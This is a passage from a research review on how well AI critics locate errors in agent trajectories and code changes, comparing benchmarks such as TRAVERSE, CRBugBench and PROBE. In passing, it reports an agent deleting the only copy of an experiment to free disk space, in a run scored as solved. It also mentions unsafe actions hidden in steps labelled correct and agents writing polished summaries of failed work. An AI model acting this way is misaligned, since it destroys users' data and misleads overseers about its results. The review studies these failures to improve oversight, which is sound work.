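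This clustering helps explain why detection is easier than localisation. A critic that catches each wrong step with probability 0.8 will notice at least one of five wrong steps more than 99.9% of the time, if its judgements are independent. Noticing any of the five is enough for detection, but localisation requires identifying the first, and the other four are wrong answers the critic could give instead. Flawed terminal runs in the corpus contain about 7.5 wrong steps on average, compared with about 2.8 in flawed software runs, which may be one reason the judges flagged flawed terminal runs more often.

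Later errors can also be easier to see than the first one. The team had language models sort 6,967 mistakes into categories, and about 45% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeated attempts at something that had already failed. Most of these actions followed from an earlier mistake. Reasoning and planning errors were more common among first mistakes, making up 46% of them. A critic that has learned to quote a visibly faulty line may therefore point to a rejected command when the first mistake was an assumption made several steps earlier.

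The end of a failed run often doesn't show that anything went wrong, either. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the final step counted as correct under the labels (a caption in the preprint gives 83.5%). For instance, the agent might write a tidy summary of work that doesn't solve the task. Part of this figure follows from the definition, since any failed run in which annotators marked no mistake ends on a step that counts as correct.

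After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. Software agents did so in 72% of runs and terminal agents in 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' higher rate to failing tests and error messages that expose a mistake the agent has overlooked. They describe the recovery findings as directional because the samples are smaller.

### Failed runs with no turning point

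Annotators marked no step as a mistake in about 43% of the failed runs in the corpus (588 in all). Rahman and colleagues interpret these as diffuse failures, in which several weak decisions add up. Some may be failures of omission, because an agent that never opens the right file can fail without taking any step that meets the three conditions.

Failures with no single turning point are a more basic problem than length for critics trained on planted errors. If a person inserts one error into a good run and the error ruins it, the run has a turning point by construction. A training set built this way would leave out the failures that have no turning point, which are 43% of natural failures. The critic would learn to expect one faulty step in every bad run. When there isn't one, it could flag a sound step or approve the run. The most useful critique might be that the agent spent twenty steps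 on a plan with little chance of success, but the critic can't attach that comment to any single passage.

The localisation scores cover only runs with a marked first mistake, so they don't measure this problem. A developer can't solve it by treating every failed run as flawed and every solved run as clean, because in another 343 runs the agent made a marked mistake and still solved the task. With the 588 diffuse failures included, the outcome and the step labels disagree in 37% of the corpus.

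Even a perfect critic of first mistakes would miss some serious harm. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. The team used a language model to audit the runs for unsafe actions. The model flagged 65, and 54% of them were in steps labeled correct. A second model gave a different estimate of how common such actions were, so the total is uncertain.

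### Longer runs in LongRCA Bench

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied much longer trajectories in *LongRCA Bench*. Their benchmark has 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five sources that include software repair, travel planning and web tasks. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps follow the one the critic should name.

In TRAVERSE, the target is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that nobody repairs before the run ends, so it may not be the first mistake. A critic has to follow each error through the later steps to see whether it is repaired. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly room prices as if they covered a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a separate arithmetic error in the budget but left the lodging total unchanged, so the correct answer is the misread price rather than the arithmetic error.

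Zhang and colleagues compared five existing methods, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best method named the exact step in 13.2% of runs. Giving the model the whole log in one prompt, the method closest to the TRAVERSE test, succeeded in 7.6%. A new method that narrows the log down in stages reached 24.1%. Stronger models helped somewhat. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole log was right 17.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

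Every run in this benchmark had failed, so the critic didn't have to judge whether anything was wrong, and the low scores come only from failing to locate the mistake.

They should also be compared with human performance. Twenty-two computer science graduate students annotated the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Two students annotating the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Two experts then resolved the disagreements, and quality control removed 60 of 1,200 runs, so the final labels should be better than a single annotator's. But for a critic that reads a run once, 40.3% is a more sensible benchmark than 100%. The disagreement would also be a problem for training, because a critic rewarded for matching one annotator would often lose reward for giving another annotator's answer.

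### Shorter runs and long reasoning

Scores are higher on shorter runs. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs in which agents answer questions or use tools to serve customers. The average length is between 3 and 16 steps, depending on the dataset and whether the agent succeeded. The best of the 20 models tested identified the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. This isn't directly comparable with TRAVERSE's 32.3%, because models also get credit here for recognising that a run contains no error.

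Annotators in this study could mark a step as correct, wrong or neutral. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that doesn't get anywhere, such as trying a dead web address. Models had the most trouble judging neutral steps and often labelled them correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of such a step may become clear only later, when the agent uses what it found or fails to. A critic trained on finished blocks of code gets no practice at judging such steps, because the code doesn't record what the programmer tried along the way.

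Long text can be hard to check even when no environment is involved. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains of reasoning that models wrote while solving problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The chains average 4,418 tokens, about eleven times the length of the tampered answers in CriticGPT's training data. Critics had to list every section that contained an error. GPT-4-turbo did best, with an average F1 of 40.8%. It caught 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged contained errors. All the critics tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

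### Is length itself the cause?

The results fall from 65.8% on short runs to about 30% on medium ones and 13.2% on long ones, but this doesn't establish that length is the cause, because the benchmarks also differ in their subjects, their definitions of a mistake and the models tested.

Rahman and colleagues make the claim directly, pointing out that the best exact localisation falls from 63.2% on science to 26.8% on software. They also write that the effect holds within each domain, but the preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Without that figure, the comparison rests on three sets of runs that differ in both length and subject, and the science set has only 38 flawed runs. Flawed terminal runs are longer on average than flawed software runs (35 steps against 28), yet the best judge did better on the terminal runs.

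Shorter runs also have fewer steps to choose from, so a random guess is right 10% of the time on a ten-step run but about 3% on a thirty-step run. Run length also affects the preprint's other measure, the average distance between the judge's answer and the true step, because a judge can't be 20 steps off on a ten-step run.

Comparisons within a dataset are better evidence. Fan and colleagues found that first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower, depending on the model, on the longest quarter of runs in each of their four datasets. Accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points. This is expected, because small errors on each step add up when the critic has to find the first mistake. But in three of the four datasets, unsuccessful runs are longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contains more runs with an error to find. The models tended to call steps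 correct, and calling every step correct earns full credit on an error-free run and none on a flawed one. Accuracy could therefore fall on the longest runs even if length made no difference to the critic.

Zhang and colleagues divided the runs from each source into thirds by the amount of text in the log. With the whole log in one prompt, accuracy on travel planning fell from 10.1% in the third with the least text to 1.3% in the third with the most. On service tasks such as placing orders, it fell from 38.9% to 11.1%. On web tasks, accuracy was highest in the middle third. On software repair, it was close to zero in every third, so it could not fall much. Zhang and colleagues say that these associations don't isolate an effect of length. An agent that struggles with a hard task writes a longer log, and the task's difficulty may also make its mistakes harder to find.

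They found no consistent decline with the number of steps after the error. This also fits the arithmetic, because the critic can object too early only at steps before the mistake. In TRAVERSE, the median first mistake comes at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in terminal runs, which may be why judges did better on terminal tasks. But the formula predicts success rates of roughly 50% and 65% for mistakes at those steps, and the best judges achieved about half that. Either their false-alarm rates are well above 3%, or they also miss the mistake and blame one of its consequences.

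A cleaner test would take one flawed run, add harmless steps to it, and measure how often the same critic still finds the mistake. If early false alarms are the main problem, steps added before the mistake should lower that rate much more than steps added after it. If the critic loses track of long text, steps added in either place should lower it. TRAVERSE, LongRCA Bench and AgentProcessBench use runs as agents produced them, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

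## Errors spread across files, and several errors at once

A critic of an agent run usually has to name one step, because later mistakes often follow from the first. A large code change may contain several unrelated bugs, or two files that are each correct but don't work together, so there may be no first mistake to name. CriticGPT's format of quotes with comments can describe most errors in a large change, but a reward tied to known bugs does little to train a critic to look for all of them.

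### Three kinds of spread-out error

In the simplest case, one line is wrong but the failure appears somewhere else. For example, a script deletes a column of data on line 12 and crashes on line 60, when it tries to plot that column. The format can handle this error, because a critic can quote line 12 and explain what will happen on line 60. But the critic may instead quote line 60 and recommend a fix that leaves the mistake on line 12 in place.

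A piece of work can also contain several independent errors. Quotes and comments suit this case well because each error gets its own comment, but finding all the errors is hard.

A dispersed error lies in how several parts fit together, so no single passage is wrong by itself. Suppose a developer changes a function to return milliseconds instead of seconds, but another file still treats the value as seconds:

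```python
# timing.py (changed)
def elapsed(start):
    return (time.monotonic() - start) * 1000

# retry.py (unchanged)
if elapsed(start) > 30:
    raise TimeoutError
```

The program used to give up on a request after 30 seconds and now gives up after 30 milliseconds. Yet the new function does what the developer intended, and the check in `retry.py` was correct when written.

Reviewers often work from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. Here the diff covers only `timing.py`. A critic that sees only the diff can flag that the rest of the program might expect milliseconds. To report the bug, it has to search the repository for every use of `elapsed`, which CriticGPT's training never required.

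Once the critic has read both files, it can describe the bug in one comment. It could quote the new return line and say that `retry.py` still expects seconds, or quote the check in `retry.py` and say that the units have changed. Both critiques are right, since the developer could fix either file. A person would probably accept both, but automatic scoring by line number would count only one as correct. The format becomes more awkward if ten files call the function and seven need updating, because the critic has to put seven locations in one comment or write seven comments about the same mistake. It works worst for faults with no single location, such as the diffuse failures in agent runs.

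Human reviewers also struggle with connections between files. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) reports a survey in which 37.7% of reviewers had difficulty assessing the overall impact of changes to several files, and 28.5% had difficulty tracking dependencies between files. People who miss errors that span files can't plant them convincingly or reward a critic for finding them.

### Credit for one bug out of five

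Suppose a piece of work contains five errors and a critic catches each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. On average it catches four, and it almost always catches at least one, but it catches all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). To catch all five 80% of the time, it would need to catch each error with probability of about 0.96.

Real errors aren't fully independent, so the critic's chance of catching all five errors can differ from 33%. It will be higher if some work is easy to check throughout and other work is hard throughout, and lower if the critic tends to stop after finding one convincing bug.

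If only one of the five bugs is a reference bug, the critic's rate of critique-bug inclusion is 80% whether or not it finds the other four. A critique gets full marks for naming only the reference bug and none for naming only the other four. Finding those four can even count against the critic if the rater can't confirm them and treats them as false alarms.

CriticGPT's contractors applied a less simple rule, since they also rated whether a critique missed other severe problems. But they could only penalise a critique for missing problems they knew about. That standard is reasonable for forty lines of code, where a contractor has a fair chance of noticing other bugs, but weak for a repository.

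### An early test with several bugs

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested errors with distant causes and multiple errors. Its benchmark, DSDBench, contains 1,117 Python data science snippets, averaging 65 lines. Every error in the benchmark crashes the program.

Some of the errors were plausible mistakes that GPT-4o inserted into working code. Others came from a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, trying to solve the same tasks. The researchers ran each faulty program with a tracing tool that recorded the line that caused the crash, the line where the crash occurred and the error message. In 356 of the 741 single-bug snippets, the cause and the crash were on different lines, which the paper calls a multi-hop error. The team made the other 376 snippets by combining single errors already traced for the same task. Each contains two to nine errors, with an average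 of 2.87.

Models had to read the code without running it and name the cause, the crash line and the error message. The prompt told them whether to expect one error or several. The table shows how often four of the models named the cause correctly. The middle columns are calculated from the single-bug score, assuming that errors are independent and that a model must get all of them right.

| Model | One bug | Expected with two bugs | Expected with three bugs | Actual score with several bugs |
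|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 15% | 6% | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7% | 19% | 8% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3% | 23% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6% | 17% | 7% | 21.4% |

Yang and colleagues call the fall dramatic and attribute it to the greater complexity of debugging several bugs at once. Much of it may arise simply because a model has more bugs to get right in each snippet. On a subset of 40 multi-bug snippets, every published score is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the team marked each snippet as a whole. If so, the models in the table did about as well as they would if their chances of finding each bug were independent, or better. Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't in the table, fell from 42.5% to zero, and independence can't explain that. For most models, though, the results don't show that a second bug makes the first one harder to find.

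The results are more encouraging when the cause is far from the crash. Models named the cause about as precisely when the crash came later as when it happened on the same line. They were much worse at predicting where the program would crash. A critic mainly needs to find the cause, so distance within a short program may matter less than expected. However, the whole program fitted on a page or two, and the researchers left bugs that span several files to future work.

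These scores are outdated, since all the models are from 2024 or early 2025. Among them, models that reason at length before answering did better on code with several bugs. On the 40-snippet subset, o1-mini identified the causes correctly 35.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o.

Little later work has tested several bugs at once. The small repair test by Granger and colleagues, which mixed human and model-inserted bugs, gave results consistent with the earlier work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) combines up to four independent one-line bugs in a program and has models repair it with as few edits as possible. It reports precision and recall for each number of bugs, as well as whether the program passes its tests. These separate scores make it easier to distinguish a model that fixes three of four bugs from one that fixes none. But the benchmark tests repair, and a model can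 repair code without being able to explain what was wrong.

### Real bugs in whole pull requests

The best recent evidence on larger changes comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, an October 2026 preprint by Yang, He and colleagues. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,800 review tasks, each built around a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before merging it into the repository. A thousand tasks come from 98 open-source repositories in five programming languages, and the other 800 from two large proprietary repositories at one company.

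The bugs occurred naturally. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the pull request's author then dealt with it. In the other half, the bug got past review and was reported and fixed later. For the bugs that got past review, the team found the earlier pull request that had last touched the lines changed by the fix, then used a language model to remove cases where that pull request hadn't introduced the bug. The team checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

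This way of tracing bugs probably leaves out some dispersed errors. If a developer fixes the milliseconds bug by editing `retry.py`, the trace leads to the last edit to that line, perhaps made years earlier, and not to the change in `timing.py`. The filter would then probably discard the case. The tasks built from reviewers' comments don't have this problem, but they cover only dispersed errors that a person noticed.

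The critic in each task is an agent that can explore a copy of the repository and run commands. It receives the diff and the pull request's title and description, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, ranked by severity. Three language models vote on whether each comment matches the known bug, and their votes agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 40 reviews. The main score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the top five comments matches the bug.

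The table gives results on the open-source tasks, averaged over the two halves.

| Model | Bug in the first comment | Bug in the top five comments | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.8% | 55.9% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 |

The best score rose by 24 percentage points in about five months, between the releases of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July. But Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as many comments, and its lead was six points when counting just the first comment in each review. The extra comments are useful if they are true, and many evidently identified real bugs, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the others were false.

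Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. The second figure is especially useful because OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT on natural bugs included only bugs that a person had already caught. Human and agent reviews together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The human figure is 50% because the team drew half of the tasks from bugs that reviewers had found and half from bugs they had missed.

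Each task has one known bug, so 71.9% is the chance of catching a particular bug, not of leaving a change free of bugs. If a pull request contained three such bugs and the agent caught each independently at that rate, it would catch all three about 37% of the time.

### Which bugs the reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a task relates to the chance of catching the bug, with the other features held fixed. They report odds ratios. If a critic catches a bug with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio of 0.5 means the feature halves the odds.

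The odds of catching a bug are multiplied by 0.591 for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. A critic that catches 72% of bugs in changes of one size would catch about 60% in changes one standard deviation larger. Changes that mix several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and configuration, are also harder to review (odds ratio 0.795). Repository size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the size of the change.

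Bugs that are visible in the diff are much easier to catch, with an odds ratio of 2.621. A critic that catches half of the other bugs would catch about 72% of the visible ones. This is the closest that CRBugBench comes to measuring errors spread across files, but the bugs that aren't visible in the diff include some that require project knowledge or running the code, as well as some that require reading other files. A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with people was substantial but not perfect (a kappa of 0.68). The regression also can't establish that visibility is the cause, because bugs that aren't visible may differ in other ways that make them hard to find.

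Scores dropped by up to 25.5% on the proprietary repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files, compared with 3,000 for the open-source ones. Only 22.8% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs, but adjusting for this difference accounts for only 20% of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models' training data included popular open-source projects but not private ones. It may also have included later fixes for some of the open-source bugs.

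Most failures came after the agent had opened the faulty file. Across six leading models, 95.6% of runs inspected the file with the bug, 80.2% produced a comment about that file, and 56.2% correctly identified the bug. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is diagnosis, not finding the right file. For errors spread across files, this may overstate the agents' ability to find the right files. In the milliseconds example, every reviewer would open `timing.py` because it is in the diff, but would miss the bug without also opening `retry.py`. Counting visits to the changed file doesn't show whether a reviewer opened `retry.py`.

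Some agents also accepted the author's account of what the code did. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both described behaviour that the code did not implement, and all the models approved the faulty condition. The same could happen with the milliseconds change, because a description saying that the function now returns milliseconds would be true and would give the critic a reason to think the change is fine.

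### What more effort buys

Reading and searching made up 75% of the agents' turns, and running code made up 8%. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Half of Opus 5's runs were still active at turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's had ended by turn 17. Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer runs may partly explain Opus 5's higher score.

The standard prompt told the agents to report only important findings. When the researchers asked for comprehensive findings instead, Opus 4.8's score in the top five rose by 5.8 points and its cost rose by 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.3 points at a similar cost. Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews, gained almost nothing on the bugs that people had caught and lost 1.8 points on the others. So earlier models could probably have found some of the bugs they missed in ordinary use, but the prompt had discouraged them from reporting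 those bugs. CriticGPT had a similar problem, which its developers addressed by searching for longer critiques.

The researchers tried five ways of using several agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average gain was 2.8 points at 3.68 times the cost. The best pooled five independent reviews and gained 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. Letting one agent send out others to investigate particular questions raised the score by 6.0 points on bugs that human review had missed but lowered it by 3.7 points on bugs that people had caught. Greater reasoning effort produced the largest gain, raising GPT-5.6 Luna's score from about 36% at its lowest setting to 57% at its highest, but at 23 times the cost.

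### Whether other benchmarks agree

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design. It traced each bug in SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects, to the pull request that introduced it. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about 33% of 174 known bugs, while Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1%.

These scores are well below CRBugBench's, although the bugs should be easier to trace to a single change. The researchers discarded bugs that a language model judged impossible to infer from the code change, and bugs that they couldn't trace to exactly one pull request. Both filters remove dispersed errors. The scores are probably low partly because the basic set-up called a model once with the diff and didn't let it explore the repository. The models were also older, the strongest being GPT-5.2.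 The gap between the benchmarks therefore doesn't measure how hard either set of bugs is.

With a second method, in which the model criticises and revises its own review, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium ones. CRBugBench's agents also found severe bugs more often. All four models found more bugs with the second method than in a single attempt, so extra effort helped, as it did in CRBugBench. In the first version of the study, the second method lowered the share of comments that were useful, but in the second version, which used three judges instead of one, it raised that share. Pereira and colleagues note that the judges agree more on which system is better than on the exact scores.

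*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) scores code review tools by running tests rather than by matching the wording of comments. It turns 234 comments by human reviewers, on 184 pull requests, into automatic tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. A tool reviews the pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code using only that review, and the tests then run on the result. Four review tools each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and 41.5% of the tests passed with at least one of the four.

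The tools did better on robustness and functional correctness than on design, documentation and maintainability. The researchers suggest that robustness and correctness problems are more local, while the others require knowledge of the wider repository and its conventions. This fits CRBugBench's results, but many comments on design and maintainability are also matters of judgement, so they would be harder to match even in a short file.

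The test scores also understate how often a tool identified the problem. Most of the tests (82%) inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they can require a particular fix. In one case, a database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type with no such limit. Claude Code pointed out the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the revised code failed the test.

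Results on both benchmarks are consistent with critics having more trouble when a problem isn't local. But neither benchmark separates dispersed errors from other kinds, and their methods of collecting bugs exclude some of the cases that would matter most. OpenAI's reviewer searches the whole repository to try to deal with dispersed errors, but a score on these benchmarks wouldn't by itself show whether it succeeds.

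### Comments that match no known bug

In a benchmark with one known bug per task, most of a critic's comments don't match that bug, but they can still be valid. In the first CR-Bench study, GPT-5.2's single-attempt reviews had a precision of only 3.6% when all unmatched comments were counted as false. Yet the judge classified 83.6% of the comments as either identifying the known bug or making some other valid suggestion. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 92 comments from their four tools by hand and found 77 of them useful. However, usefulness is a looser standard than identifying a bug because it includes suggestions about style. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, even though it rarely found the known bug.

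Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *PROBE*. They took 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents then searched the original code for bugs. The highest recall was 20.8%, and no agent's precision exceeded 8.1%. To check whether the unmatched reports were wrong, the researchers had other models examine 100 reports from each of nine agents and try to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. These models confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports. A person checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with 93% of them, excluding cases that either the person or the models had found inconclusive.

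Precision is low partly because the answer key leaves out bugs in the original code that maintainers hadn't yet fixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%. The agents also reported a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or wrong comparisons, made up 19% of the reports and 10% of the fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a kind of input the program is supposed to accept, made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes.

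Some unmatched reports are still false, and the proportion varies between models. For three of the nine models, between 64% and 73% of reports were valid. A real bug may also not be worth fixing. The researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade.

A reward based on a list of known bugs could teach the critic not to report real ones. In the earlier example, a correct comment earns 3 points and a false alarm loses 1. In PROBE, about 85% of reports were valid, but only about 7% matched a known bug. At those rates, if the reward counts every valid report as correct, the average report earns 3 × 0.85 − 0.15 = 2.4 points. If it counts only matches, the average report loses 0.72 points, so the critic scores higher by reporting nothing. A developer can avoid this by judging unmatched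 comments separately, but must then investigate each one in the repository instead of comparing it with an answer key.

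## Bugs that show only when the code runs

A critic that reads both `timing.py` and `retry.py` can find the milliseconds bug without running anything, because the two files together contain all the evidence. An execution-dependent bug is a flaw that shows reliably only when the code runs in its real environment. Reading may miss it for two reasons. The text may lack a fact that determines whether the code is wrong, such as which version of a library the user has installed. Or the text may contain all the necessary facts, but finding the bug from them requires a long computation. More reasoning can help with the computation, but it can't supply a missing fact.

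### When the deciding fact is missing

Suppose a Python program picks two reviewers at random:

```python
import random

reviewers = {"Ana", "Ben", "Chloe", "Dev"}
pair = random.sample(reviewers, 2)
```

The curly brackets make `reviewers` a set, a collection with no fixed order. According to the Python documentation's *random* page, `random.sample` accepts either a set or a sequence, such as a list, in Python 3.10. From version 3.11 it accepts only a sequence, so the last line stops the program with a `TypeError`. Whether the code works therefore depends on which version runs it, and nothing in the code shows which version that will be.

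Hettinger (2021) made this change in *Remove random module features deprecated in 3.9* by replacing a warning with an error. It also affected established software such as Mercurial, a version-control system, whose code Gomès (2022) had to change in *adapt to Python 3.11 BC breakage with `random.sample`*.

A critic that reads only the code can at best write a conditional comment, saying that the line fails on Python 3.11 or later and that `random.sample(sorted(reviewers), 2)` works on both 3.10 and 3.11. The comment is useful, but its reward would depend on which version the rater runs. The rater would see the predicted crash on 3.11, but on 3.10 the program works, so the rater may mark the comment as a nitpick. A critic also can't add such a warning to every library call, because readers would miss the ones that matter.

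Sometimes the missing fact is elsewhere in the repository. If a configuration file requires Python 3.11, a critic can settle the question by reading that file. Running the code settles it only if the test environment matches the real one. A critic that runs the program on Python 3.10 will see it work, with at most a warning.

Besides versions, bugs can depend on input data and outside services. The expression `int(row["age"])` fails on a row with no age, and a program that reads replies from a weather service breaks when the service changes its format. Timing bugs are a partial exception, because a careful reader can often see from the code that two processes might update the same bank balance at once and lose one of the updates. But the reader can't tell how often this will happen, and a test run may not trigger it.

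### When the computation is long

The text of the next program contains every fact that matters. The function `steps` counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1, where each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The loop at the bottom tallies the counts.

```python
def steps(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
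        count += 1
    return count

tally = [0] * 100
for n in range(1, 28):
    tally[steps(n)] += 1
```

The program crashes on the last pass through the loop because 27 takes 111 steps and the list has only 100 places. The list looks long enough because no number up to 26 takes more than 23 steps. Anyone who runs the program finds the bug at once, but a critic that only reads the code has to work through all 111 steps or already know how many 27 takes. A language model may well know this, because 27 is a famous case of this puzzle, so a correct critique wouldn't prove that the model had done the computation.

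### The competition-code experiment

In their competition-programming experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair without running either. A test suite identified the correct programs, so the team could check directly whether critiques helped people judge correctly. In most of their other work, they assumed that critiques that catch more problems lead to better labels.

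The problems resembled those in Code Contests, a DeepMind collection. An early critic, about the size of GPT-4, wrote one critique of each program in the pair.

Contractors did slightly better with critiques, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

McAleese and colleagues suspect a mismatch in compute was the cause. If ChatGPT solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the team can find that success by sampling 100 solutions and running the tests, but the critic gets only one attempt to explain what is wrong with the failing program. If the critic finds the decisive bug in 5% of attempts, 28 independent attempts would produce at least one good critique 76% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise it among the others. The team didn't study in depth what happens when the critic gets more compute.

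Other explanations fit the result too:

- The bugs may have been execution-dependent. A competition program can fail because it is too slow on one very large input, or because it mishandles a case that arises only after thousands of steps.
- The critic may not have known how to solve the problem. Running the code would then have helped less, because the critic wouldn't have known what output to expect.
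- The critic may have raised plausible objections to the correct program as well as the faulty one, which wouldn't help a contractor choose between them.
- The critic may have found the bug, but the contractor may not have believed it. Twenty minutes is a short time to verify an unfamiliar claim about a hard problem without testing it.

Letting the contractors run code in some trials, and the critic in others, would help separate these explanations. The published experiment did not make this comparison, so it is weak evidence that the difficulty came from having to read the code without running it. It is better evidence that a critic that does well on planted bugs can still be of little help when the bugs are hard enough.

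### Predicting a program's output

Researchers can measure the second difficulty separately by giving a model a program and its input and asking what the program will do. The model can't run anything, but it has all the facts it needs. The standard test for this used to be CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. Meta trained a model partly on records of Python programs running, and *CWM* (2025) reports that it scored 94.3% on CRUXEval when it reasoned before answering.

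In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99%. They then gave the models ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. GPT-5.2 got every input right for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5.2's original score probably came partly from familiarity with the benchmark. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, its accuracy on the original inputs dropped from 99% to 76%, the same as on the new inputs. Renaming the variables also lowered it to 76%. The researchers used each model's default settings, so the two models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

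Their results on crashes are more relevant to critics. They collected inputs that made the functions crash with a Python exception. The original CRUXEval prompt asks for an output and doesn't mention exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 15% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. Adding an instruction about exceptions, with one example, raised these figures to 81% and 98%. So the models could predict most of the crashes, but often invented a normal output when the prompt didn't mention exceptions.

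Critics are already prompted to look for faults, so they should be closer to the higher figures. But looking for crashes can produce false alarms. When the prompt mentioned both exceptions and types, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro did not have this problem, and its accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 99%.

`TypeError`, the exception in the `random.sample` example, was the most common kind in this collection and one of the hardest to predict. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro named it 28% of the time. But these functions don't test whether a model knows which version of Python is running, so the results provide little evidence about missing facts.

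Data science code uses libraries more. Yang and colleagues tested models on 96 single-bug programs from DSDBench. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, predicted the right error message 54% of the time, compared with 34% for DeepSeek-V3. Both models are now old, but later results also show a large benefit from reasoning.

### Longer executions

The most recent measurements use much longer computations than CRUXEval does. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard competition problems. Each case has two inputs, and the program runs longer on one of them.

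The models had no tools and had to predict the final output for both inputs. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of certain variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ended. The table gives the share of completed answers that were correct.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
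|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning made the biggest difference, doubling GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the shorter runs. The longer runs were harder for every model in the table. Across 1,372 pairs of Python runs, the four models with high reasoning were right on the shorter input but wrong on the longer one 339 times, and the reverse happened only 26 times.

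The questions about variables were harder than the questions about output, although they also required exact JSON and, usually, several correct values at once. They matter for critics because explaining a bug often depends on knowing a variable's value on a particular line. A model that gets the output right may therefore still be unable to explain how the program produced it.

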